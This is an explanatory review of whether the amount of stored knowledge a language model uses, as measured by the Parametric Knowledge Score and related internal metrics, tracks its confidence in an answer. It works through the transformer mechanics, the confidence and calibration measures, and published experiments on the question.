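# Does a language model's use of stored knowledge track its confidence in an answer?

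## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and leaves a great deal of factual information in them, so the model can answer many questions without looking anything up. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tested models of up to about 11 billion weights and reported results on standard question-answering tests that rivalled those of systems with access to documents. It also reported that the model gives no indication of what it drew on and produces realistic-looking answers when unsure.

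Stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is information a model can produce from its trained weights without reading it in the prompt. This information can be false. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) counts even "Paris is the capital of Italy" as parametric knowledge if a model learned it in training. An answer can also come from the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

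An answer from memory looks much the same whether it is solid or a guess, so there is some interest in signals inside the model that would distinguish the two. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the amount of stored knowledge a model uses to answer a question "positively correlates with the confidence the model has about its generated answer". They spend only two sentences on this hypothesis, as motivation for feeding the Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) to a classifier, and give no derivation. The classifier predicts whether answers are correct, not how confident the model is. The hypothesis describes a tendency over many questions, so a single exception would not refute it.

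Testing the hypothesis requires ways to measure "use" and "confidence", and both depend on how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. One of its examples is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

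The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this version of GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position collect information from itself and earlier positions, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer (FFN) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it:

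vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position (here the word "by") and converts it into one score for each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the answer is longer than one token, the model adds the chosen token to the input and runs again.

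Geva and colleagues found that recall usually takes three steps. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers first add many attributes of the subject, "Beats Music", to the vector at its last token. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. When they blocked attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. They studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so we can learn little from their account about what happens when recall fails.

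The logit lens applies a model's final conversion to an intermediate vector, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. This is possible because every layer adds to the same running vector. At the 40th layer of GPT-2, applying the lens to the vector for "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Comparing the results at two points in the model shows how the computation between them changed the probabilities.

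The logit lens sometimes fails because training doesn't require intermediate vectors to make sense under the final conversion. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method doesn't give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, the way a given feature is represented can change from one layer to the next. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer and applies it before the final conversion.

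### Four quantities that come apart

The knowledge a model has, the knowledge it uses, its confidence, and whether its answer is right are easy to confuse. An example from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, shows how they differ. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses" had a probability close to zero and appeared in none of 1,000 sampled answers.

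Gekhman and colleagues had also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to separate right answers from wrong ones. For this question, it ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, above every wrong candidate. They define knowledge as the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. Gemma gets 8 of 8 pairs right by the classifier's scores and 3 of 8 by the probabilities of its own answers.

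On this definition, the model has the fact but does not use it, and its answer is confident and wrong. It presumably used another piece of stored knowledge instead, the link between B58 and the engine. The hypothesis concerns how much stored knowledge goes into an answer, whether or not it is the relevant piece. Knowledge use could therefore well have been high here, though nobody measured it.

Models often have a fact without using it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model encodes a fact if it supplies the fact correctly more than half the time when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They say it knows the fact if it correctly answers each of four questions more than half the time, including two that ask for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%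 of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without extra reasoning before the answer. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig there.

Other studies using different methods point the same way. *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) extracted facts from models and then checked whether the models applied them in a later task, because a model can have a fact without using it. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) restricted the output to a curated set of entities, and accuracy rose substantially. Some of that rise may come from easier guessing, since the restriction rules out many wrong answers.

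A model can use a lot of stored knowledge and still have little confidence in its answer. If the two associations of "B58" had been equally strong, for example, the model might have finished with a probability of 0.48 for BMW and 0.47 for Volvo. An answer can also be correct when the other three quantities are all low. A model with no record of where a Belgian composer was born might give "Brussels" a probability of 0.2 and happen to be right.

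### Kinds of confidence, and how to score them

Probability confidence is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its own answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. If the first token has probability 0.9 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the answer has probability 0.45. Long answers get low values just because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is about 0.67 here. Another problem is that the probability of a single answer is split between different wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

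Entropy describes the whole distribution rather than just the chosen answer. It is the sum of −p log p over all the options, and it is low when most of the probability is on a few of them. With four options and logarithms to base 2, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24 bits, while four equal probabilities of 0.25 give the maximum of 2 bits. High entropy over the next token does not always mean low confidence in the fact, since the probability may only be spread over different ways to begin the sentence.

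A third measure of confidence is agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked a question several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If 8 out of 10 answers are "Apple", agreement is 0.8. Measuring agreement doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. Liu and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, before the model answers in one version of the prompt and afterwards in another. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. A model's wording can also express more or less confidence, as with "it is certain that" and "there is a possibility that". In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had a model judge political statements true or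 false. They found only a weak correlation between its internal certainty and how assertive its explanations sounded.

If the measures of confidence disagree, the hypothesis could hold for one and fail for another. Answer probability is the most natural candidate, because feed-forward layers change the output probabilities directly. A number that the model writes in reply to a second prompt is less directly connected to those layers.

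Any of these numbers can differ from how often the model is right. A model is calibrated when the two match. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, it should get 80 right, and a model that gets 60 right is overconfident by 20 points. The calibration error for a whole test is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at 90% and gets 35 right (a gap of 20 points), and another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right (no gap), its calibration error is 10 points.

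AUC measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving all four confidences would change the calibration but not the AUC. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

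A probe, such as the classifier in the Volvo example, also produces a number between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to call that number the model's confidence. But researchers train a probe on answers that they, or an automatic judge, have already marked right or wrong. Its output estimates correctness with the help of those labels, and the model's own answer does not depend on it. Here are the scores from Gekhman and colleagues for four of the six candidate answers:

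| Candidate | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

For "BMW", the probe's score and the answer probability are almost as far apart as they could be. Gekhman and colleagues also caution that a probe that classifies single answers as right or wrong may be detecting the model's uncertainty rather than its knowledge, since a model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. They therefore rank candidate answers to the same question.

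If a classifier can predict correctness from a measure of knowledge use, then that measure carries information about correctness, but more use need not go with more confidence, or even with more correct answers. A flexible classifier does just as well when more use goes with fewer correct answers, or when right answers cluster in the middle of the range and wrong ones at both ends.

### Why more use might mean more confidence

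The intuition behind the hypothesis is that a well-learned fact should strongly favor one answer. Training on text that repeats a fact many times, in many wordings, should produce weights that respond to the subject and relation with a large addition in the direction of the answer. This raises the answer's score, which softmax converts into a higher probability. For example, if ten candidate tokens have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.1. Adding 2 to one token's score raises its probability to 0.45, and adding 4 instead raises it to 0.86. A poorly learned fact would add little and leave the probabilities spread out.

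A larger push means higher confidence only if it goes to a single answer. If the layers add 4 to the scores of two of the ten candidates, the total push doubles, but each candidate ends with a probability of 0.47, so confidence is about half as high. The push must also favour the answer the model ends up giving. A layer that moves probability away from an early favourite also makes a large change, but it may leave the model less sure than before. The result also depends on which layers one counts, because when a question is so easy that the early layers settle it, later layers have little to change.

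The hypothesis also assumes that a strong push reflects the particular fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. For a question about a capital, such a head would raise the scores of many capitals, whatever the country. The heads' effect on the output mostly did not depend on the subject, though preliminary results suggested that this is less true in larger models. The same concern applies to feed-forward layers, where part of what looks like recall of a fact may be only recognition of the type of answer.

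A score based only on feed-forward layers would also miss stored knowledge that comes from attention heads. Geva and colleagues found that heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions, and that these heads often stored links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

A model that copies an answer from a document in its prompt can be very confident while using little stored knowledge. The simple form of the hypothesis therefore suits questions answered from memory, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs separate treatment. Even for questions answered from memory, a positive correlation between confidence and the use of stored knowledge would not show that the use produces the confidence, because well-known subjects may raise both.

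Under this hypothesis, stored knowledge can be false. A false association reinforced in training can influence an answer as strongly as a true one, so a confident error based on such an association is consistent with the hypothesis. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a pattern, over many questions, of confident answers that draw little on the weights or hesitant answers that draw on them heavily.

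## How the use of stored knowledge is scored

Researchers cannot directly observe how much stored knowledge goes into an answer, so they calculate a proxy from the model's internal vectors. Liu and colleagues' classifier uses a proxy called the Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS). Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) introduced PKS in *ReDeEP* for a different purpose, to detect answers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that contradict the supplied document or have no support in it. They describe PKS as an intuitive proxy that may not be exact.

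PKS measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. This measures knowledge use only if feed-forward layers store the knowledge and a prediction read from the middle of the model is meaningful, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

### Feed-forward layers as the store of facts

One can write a feed-forward layer as a list of paired vectors, called keys and values. The layer multiplies the incoming vector x by each key, passes the result through its nonlinear function f, and uses what comes out as the weight of the matching value:

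feed-forward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Suppose x is (1, 2), one key is (1, 1) and another is (1, −1). Their dot products with x are 3 and −1. If f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the first value vector gets a weight of 3 in the output and the second gets a weight of 0. A key therefore tests for a pattern, and the layer adds the key's value to the residual stream when the pattern is present. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a key might match the company's name, and its value might raise the score of "Apple".

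This description comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) and is the main reason Sun and colleagues treat these layers as the model's memory. They also cite *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) for the claim that the layers are critical for using stored knowledge. In *FACTUM* (2026), Dassen, Kotula and colleagues also point to experiments in which editing feed-forward layers changed the facts in the model's output. Such experiments show that feed-forward layers take part in recall, but a fact could depend on other parts of the model too.

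Attention is one such part, since the heads that Geva and colleagues studied often stored facts in their own weights. PKS excludes this contribution by design, because the measurement starts after attention has added its output.

Their account of recall raises another problem, because it places much of the feed-forward layers' contribution early in the network and at the last token of the subject, here "Music". Researchers compute PKS at the answer's tokens instead. If current models recall facts in the same way, a layer that writes "owned by Apple" into the vector for "Beats Music" adds nothing to PKS, and neither does the attention head that later carries this information to the end of the prompt. PKS would measure only what feed-forward layers do at the answer's tokens, such as strengthening a candidate answer already present there.

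### From two vectors to one number

Take one position in the text and one layer. PKS compares the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output with the residual stream just after:

before = vector entering the layer + attention output

after = before + feed-forward output

Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to both vectors. They rescale each one with the model's final normalization step, multiply it by the output matrix, and apply softmax. This gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, p from the vector before the feed-forward layer and q from the vector after it.

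The distance between p and q is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

PKS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The sums run over every token in the vocabulary. Comparing p with q directly would give an infinite result if any token had some probability in p and none in q, and using the average of the two avoids this. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats and ranges from 0, if the two distributions are identical, to about 0.693, if no token has a nonzero probability in both.

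This score is for one layer at one token. Sun and colleagues average it over the tokens of the answer, which gives one score per layer, or 32 for a 32-layer model.

Averaging over tokens makes the score depend on how the model words its answer. Suppose a feed-forward layer changes the prediction by 0.30 nats at the token "Apple" and by 0.02 at every other token. The answer "Apple" then scores 0.30. The answer "Beats Music is owned by Apple", which is seven tokens including the full stop, scores (0.30 + 6 × 0.02)/7, or 0.06. The first score is five times the second, even though the model may have used the fact equally in both answers.

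### What the number leaves out

An example with three candidate words shows how PKS relates to confidence. Suppose a feed-forward layer changes their probabilities from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The average of the two distributions is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The sum for the first distribution is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.081. The sum for the second is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.092. Adding half of each sum gives a PKS of about 0.086 nats. The layer has doubled the probability of the leading word, as the hypothesis predicts.

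| Before | After | PKS (nats) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.086 | rises from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.086 | falls from 0.8 to 0.4 |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0 | stays at 0.96 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.310 | stays at 0.8, for another word |

The reverse change gets the same score, although it leaves the model less sure. A layer that leaves a near-certain prediction unchanged scores zero. The highest score in the table goes to a layer that replaces one top candidate with another without changing the model's confidence. PKS measures the size of a change, not its direction. The score is also the same whether the first candidate is the right answer or a common misconception.

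When scores are added up across layers, the total depends on the intermediate probabilities as well as the first and last ones. If one layer moves the probabilities from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the next moves them back, the two scores add up to 0.17 with no net effect on the answer. If two layers share the move to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) equally, passing through (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), their scores add up to 0.044, about half of what a single layer would get for the same result.

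PKS could still correlate with confidence. If feed-forward layers usually sharpen predictions, large changes would tend to go with high final probabilities. But the definition of PKS doesn't guarantee this, so it can only be established by measuring trained models.

### Objections to the logit lens

PKS inherits the weaknesses of the logit lens, which fails on some models and can mislead when the way a model represents a feature drifts from layer to layer. When the lens fails, PKS is the distance between two distributions that the model does not use. Drift could also inflate the score, because a feed-forward layer that only converts a feature from one format to another would change what the lens shows without adding knowledge. Dassen and colleagues cite the tuned-lens paper when they call PKS an unreliable proxy.

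Some directions in the residual stream are almost invisible to the lens because the output matrix hardly responds to them. A layer can write a lot of information into these directions without changing any word's probability. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions to which the output matrix responds least, which they call the dark space. In the two models they examined most closely, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they shuffled this part of the vectors between token positions in layers 20 to 23 and left the rest in place.

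The shuffling affected the models' use of a supplied passage much more than their recall of stored facts. One test supplies a passage containing a false fact and checks whether the model ranks the passage's answer above the true one. Qwen3-8B ranked the passage's answer higher in 88% of cases normally and in 22% after the shuffling. Its accuracy on yes/no questions about cities, sports and celebrities, asked without a passage, fell by only one or two percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern more weakly. Its rate on the passage test fell from 83% to 65%, and its accuracy on the questions barely changed.

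This is partly reassuring about PKS, because what the lens doesn't capture seems to matter more for using a document than for recalling a fact. But the recall questions were easy, and both models got at least 95% of them right to begin with. As a comparison, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled directions that the lens does capture, chosen to do equal damage to general language modelling. Qwen3-8B's recall accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points, so the questions were hard enough to reveal damage in that model. Llama's recall did not change, so its stable scores are weaker evidence that recall depends little on what the lens doesn't capture. The recall questions were also yes/no, so the models didn't have to produce a name, which is where PKS is supposed to be informative.

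### Measuring force, or following the prediction

Dassen and colleagues propose to do without the lens. Their Parametric Force Score (PFS) is the length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream:

PFS = ‖after − before‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of the feed-forward output)

If the layer adds (3, 4), the PFS is 5. The calculation doesn't require a vocabulary or any assumptions about what intermediate vectors mean, so it works equally well in early and late layers.

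However, PFS does not measure the feed-forward layer's effect on the answer. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and the layer adds another (3, 4). The stream doubles in length but keeps the same direction. Because the logit lens rescales vectors before reading them, its distributions before and after the addition are identical, so PKS is 0, while PFS is 5. When two candidates are nearly equal in probability, a short vector in the right direction may move a lot of probability from one to the other, which gives a low PFS and a high PKS. PFS also has no upper limit and depends on the general scale of the vectors in a layer, so its values cannot be compared between models.

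Dassen and colleagues expected high PFS to mean that the model is "confidently corroborating" the document with its own knowledge. This is close to the hypothesis about use and confidence, but they tested it against whether citations were correct, not against a measure of confidence. They report detecting wrong citations better with PFS than with PKS. With one type of classifier on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, AUC rose from 0.613 to 0.687. But they also replaced ECS with their own measure at the same time, so the improvement may have little to do with PFS. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether PFS or PKS is the better measure of stored knowledge.

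A third approach looks at whole layers. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2026) measures the use of internal knowledge by tracking how the model's predicted tokens change across its layers. These changes reflect the output of attention as well as that of the feed-forward layer, so the measure can pick up facts that arrive through attention heads, which PKS and PFS miss. For the same reason, it has trouble distinguishing a fact recalled through attention from one copied from the prompt. It also requires reading predictions from intermediate vectors, so the objections to the logit lens still apply.

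| Score | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| PKS | predictions before and after the feed-forward layer | recall through attention; changes the lens cannot see |
| PFS | vectors before and after the feed-forward layer | recall through attention; any effect on the answer |
| LUMINA's internal score | predictions across successive layers | the difference between attention and feed-forward output |

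### Which layers and which tokens

Two studies that use the same formula can still measure different things, because each has to choose which layers and tokens to include. Sun and colleagues compute PKS for every layer and find that in the later layers it correlates with unsupported answers. They call the layers with a strong correlation "Knowledge FFNs". Their detector uses the best layers, and they tune the number of layers on labelled data. For Llama 3 8B, the token-by-token version used 30 of the 32 layers on one data set and a single layer on another.

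This tuning is reasonable for a detector, but it is a weak basis for claims about where knowledge is stored. The layers got their name because they track unsupported answers, not because an independent test showed that they hold facts. Researchers who want to know how PKS relates to confidence would do better to choose the layers in advance or report all of them.

Papers differ in how they handle a model's layers. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) always uses the last 10% of layers, because work on editing models places facts mainly in the later feed-forward layers. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports differences for every layer along with their average. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a classifier a separate score for each of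 the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6b and uses feature selection to remove redundant scores.

The choice of layers affects the strength of the results. When Chen and colleagues tested how PKS responds to useful text in the prompt, the rank correlation strengthened from −0.16 with the last 4 layers to −0.30 with the last 7 and −0.39 with the last 13.

| Study | Score | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | PKS | 1 to 30, tuned for each model and data set | all answer tokens, or chunks of the answer |
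| Tang and colleagues | PKS | every layer | all answer tokens |
| Tan and colleagues | PKS | all 28, as separate features | averaged within each sentence |
| Chen and colleagues | PKS | last 10% | all answer tokens |
| Dassen and colleagues | PFS | all for a 3B model, the most predictive 25% for an 8B model | only the digit of a citation |

The last row differs most from the others. Dassen and colleagues score a single token, the digit in a reference such as "Source: 1". The prompt determines which document is number 1, so the model cannot have learned this in training. A long feed-forward output vector at that digit is therefore hard to interpret as recall of the digit. They interpret it as a check of the cited claim against memory. That is possible, but the layer could also produce a long vector while doing something else.

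Even when an answer is a single token, a researcher must decide which vector to use to score it. When "Apple" follows "by", the model predicts "Apple" from the vector at "by" and uses the vector at "Apple" to predict the next token. Kuleshova and colleagues specify that their measure of context use takes the vector from which the model predicts the token. The formula of Sun and colleagues, as written, uses the vector at the token's own position. This shifts the scores by one token, which hardly changes the average over a long answer. With a one-word answer, however, it could mean scoring the prediction of the full stop that follows instead of the answer itself.

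Tan and colleagues at Pegasi AI also compute PKS for answers that another model wrote. They run text from GPT-4.1 mini through the much smaller Qwen3-0.6b and score how the smaller model processes it. This may help detect unsupported sentences, but the score describes the smaller model's response to the text, so it cannot show how much stored knowledge GPT-4.1 mini used.

Absolute PKS values are also hard to compare across studies. Sun and colleagues multiply PKS by 100,000 to make it readable in one of their plots, while Chen and colleagues report an average difference of 0.214 between two conditions. With values this far apart, the two implementations probably differ in more than the choice of layers, perhaps in how they average over the vocabulary. A threshold for "high" PKS from one study therefore can't be applied to another, and only comparisons within a study are safe.

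### Does PKS respond to a change in stored knowledge?

A measure of knowledge use should go up when a model gains knowledge and draws on it. Tang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They collected 300 news articles from 2025, published after their models were trained, and had a larger model write 600 questions about them. They then stored the articles in extra weights added to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained a small set of these weights, called an adapter, for each passage and kept the model's original weights fixed. They trained each adapter on the passage, a rewritten version of it, and three questions with answers.

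With the adapters and no article in the prompt, average PKS was higher than in the unmodified model, and most of the increase was in the late layers. PKS with the adapters alone was also higher than when the unmodified model had the articles in its prompt. With both the adapters and the articles, PKS was higher than with the articles alone.

This partly supports PKS, because it shows that the score doesn't reflect only the contents of the prompt. In the first comparison, both versions of the model got the same question and no document, so the difference in their scores must come from the weights.

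It is less clear whether PKS rose because the model used the new facts. The adapters conveyed few of them in a usable form. Accuracy rose from 7.16% to 9.16%, a net gain of about 12 questions out of 600, while the unmodified model reached 64% with the articles in its prompt. A rise in average PKS over all the questions therefore comes mostly from answers that were still wrong. In those cases, the model may have drawn on the articles without success, or it may have produced different guesses. Comparing PKS on the questions the model got right only with the adapters to PKS on the rest would help to separate these possibilities.

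Another difficulty is that Tang and colleagues placed the adapters in the feed-forward layers, whose output PKS measures. Any training there changes that output, even training that teaches the model a style of answering but no facts. To rule out such an effect, one would need to measure PKS with an adapter that has no relevant content. They had two candidate adapters but do not report PKS for either.

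One candidate control was a general question-answering adapter, trained on a mixture of 400 examples. Tang and colleagues used it in a separate accuracy test with questions that combine several facts. On one of the test's two data sets, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 14.00% to 24.66%, while adapters trained on the relevant passages reached only 18.33%. Practice in the task can evidently change this model's answers more than the content of the documents does. The other candidate was a network that generates adapters directly from documents. Its adapters came out nearly identical whatever the document, so Tang and colleagues left them out of the PKS analysis, although they would have been well suited as a control.

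Answer length may also affect PKS. Tang and colleagues observe that models with document adapters tend to answer briefly. Asked what a singer had fractured in an accident, the model with an adapter answered "her nose", while the unmodified model wrote a sentence about her ankle. Since PKS is an average over tokens, a shorter answer with fewer routine words could score higher even if the model used no more stored knowledge. Scoring both models on the same fixed text would remove this effect.

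Chen and colleagues tested PKS by reducing the need for stored knowledge. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 1,513 questions about the relatives of public figures, such as who an actress's father is. Each question came with one of four short texts: an unrelated paragraph, a summary of the person's career, the family relation stated in reverse (that she is the child of a named man), or the answer itself. If PKS tracks reliance on memory, it should fall as the text becomes more useful.

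PKS fell slightly when the text contained the relation, but hardly differed between the unrelated paragraph and the career summary. The clearest drop was from the reversed relation to the direct answer. A random score from the reversed-relation condition is higher than a random score from the direct-answer condition about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Two more experiments by Chen and colleagues support this. In one, a model had to name the genus of a species while the prompt supplied its phylum, class, order and so on, one at a time. PKS fell with each new piece of information but levelled off when later steps only repeated the last one, so the number of steps does not explain the decline. In the other, removing web search results from the final step of a research task raised PKS.

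These results fit the idea that PKS reflects reliance on memory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Useful text makes a question easier, and the feed-forward layers may have less to change when a question is easy. Chen and colleagues compared PKS with two ordinary measures of uncertainty, entropy and log-probability, on the same family questions. Both followed the usefulness of the text more closely than PKS did, with rank correlations of 0.49 for entropy and 0.47 for log-probability, against 0.29 for PKS. In this experiment, the model's uncertainty was a better indicator than PKS of whether the model had to rely on memory.

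Chen and colleagues chose questions about family relations because the model was unlikely to have memorized the answers. PKS was therefore highest where the model had to answer from its weights but probably had not learned the fact. Its feed-forward layers may have been shifting probability among plausible names without a strong association to favor one. If so, a high PKS can accompany either a guess, which would imply low confidence, or a well-learned fact, which would imply high confidence.

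## Testing the score on questions answered from memory

A high PKS can accompany either a guess or a well-learned fact, so it isn't obvious that the score should be related to the quality of an answer. The main evidence that it is comes from the first experiment of Liu and colleagues, who had six models answer questions with no supporting text, then trained classifiers to predict from PKS which answers were right. The classifiers did moderately well on trivia questions and little better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

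### Six models and two sets of questions

The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion weights. All are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests after the initial training on text. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading systems.

The trivia questions come from the TriviaQA data set. One asks what Jonas Hanway invented in the late 1750s, and the expected answer is the umbrella. The prompt asked for a single word or phrase. An answer counted as right if it exactly matched one of the data set's accepted answers, or if GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged it correct. Questions a model did not attempt counted as wrong. The other data set, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions with four options, and the models had to reply with only the letter A, B, C or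 D.

For each answer, Liu and colleagues calculated PKS at every layer and gave the values to a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether PKS at layer 20 is above 0.05, and then classifies the answer as right or wrong. The trees differ because each considers only a random selection of layers at each step, and the forest combines their classifications into one score. Each forest had 300 trees, with no limit on the number of tests in a tree. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the PKS values of an answer's tokens in this experiment, although they average them in their later experiment with documents.

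It is unclear how many trivia questions they used, because the main text gives 6,557 as the number left after filtering out questions with poor supporting documents, while an appendix gives 11,683. The 80/20 split between training and testing does not explain the difference, since 80% of 11,683 is 9,346. Depending on which total is right, the test set had about 1,311 or 2,337 questions. If 60% of the answers are right and the AUC is 0.75, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of 0.026 for the smaller test set and 0.019 for the larger one. Either margin is small enough to rule out chance performance, but a difference of 0.02 between two methods could be sampling error. For MMLU, they trained on 14,042 questions and tested on 1,531.

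### Moderate success on trivia

The table shows the results on TriviaQA. The majority baseline always predicts the more common outcome, which is "right" for five of the models and "wrong" for Qwen 2.5 3B. "Stated" is the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model reported after answering.

| Model | Majority accuracy | PKS accuracy | Stated accuracy | PKS AUC | Logit-lens AUC | Stated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
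| Llama 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.725 | 0.599 | 0.768 | 0.847 | 0.512 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.743 | 0.835 | 0.537 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.723 | 0.747 | 0.592 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.650 | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.826 | 0.736 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.695 | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.687 |

With PKS, the forest ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one about three times in four. Liu and colleagues call PKS alone "strongly predictive" of correctness here, which seems too generous given the accuracies. PKS beats the majority baseline by 13 points for Llama 2 13B and Qwen 2.5 3B, but by only 3.4 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.8 points for Gemma 2 9B. Neither of the last two gains is statistically significant.

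The logit-lens features did better than PKS for every model, by 0.024 to 0.111 in AUC. At each layer, these features measure the entropy of the lens's distribution, the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model went on to produce, and whether that token is among the most probable. The forests relied most on the final layer's entropy and negative log-probability, which are ordinary measures of confidence. Earlier layers were also useful, since forests trained only on them did better than forests trained only on the final layer.

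Stated confidence predicted correctness worse than PKS for four of the models and better for two. For Llama 3 8B it reached an AUC of 0.783, against 0.729 for PKS, and for Qwen 2.5 7B 0.736, against 0.715. It did better for these two models without any training on labelled answers, even though the forests had learned from thousands of them. Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence predicted correctness poorly when the model was asked for it after answering, but when the model was asked beforehand how confident it was of answering correctly, the AUC was 0.742, slightly above the 0.723 for PKS.

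Liu and colleagues suggest that PKS succeeds because feed-forward layers contribute differently depending on how closely a question resembles the training data. That is plausible, but some of the success may come from the form of the answers. A refusal counts as wrong, and a reply such as "I don't know" consists of common words whose PKS could differ from that of a name. A forest that had only learned to spot refusals would predict some errors correctly without measuring how much stored knowledge went into the real answers. Longer answers might also be wrong more often, which would help the forest predict errors. Leaving out refusals and comparing answers of the same length would show how much of the AUC remains.

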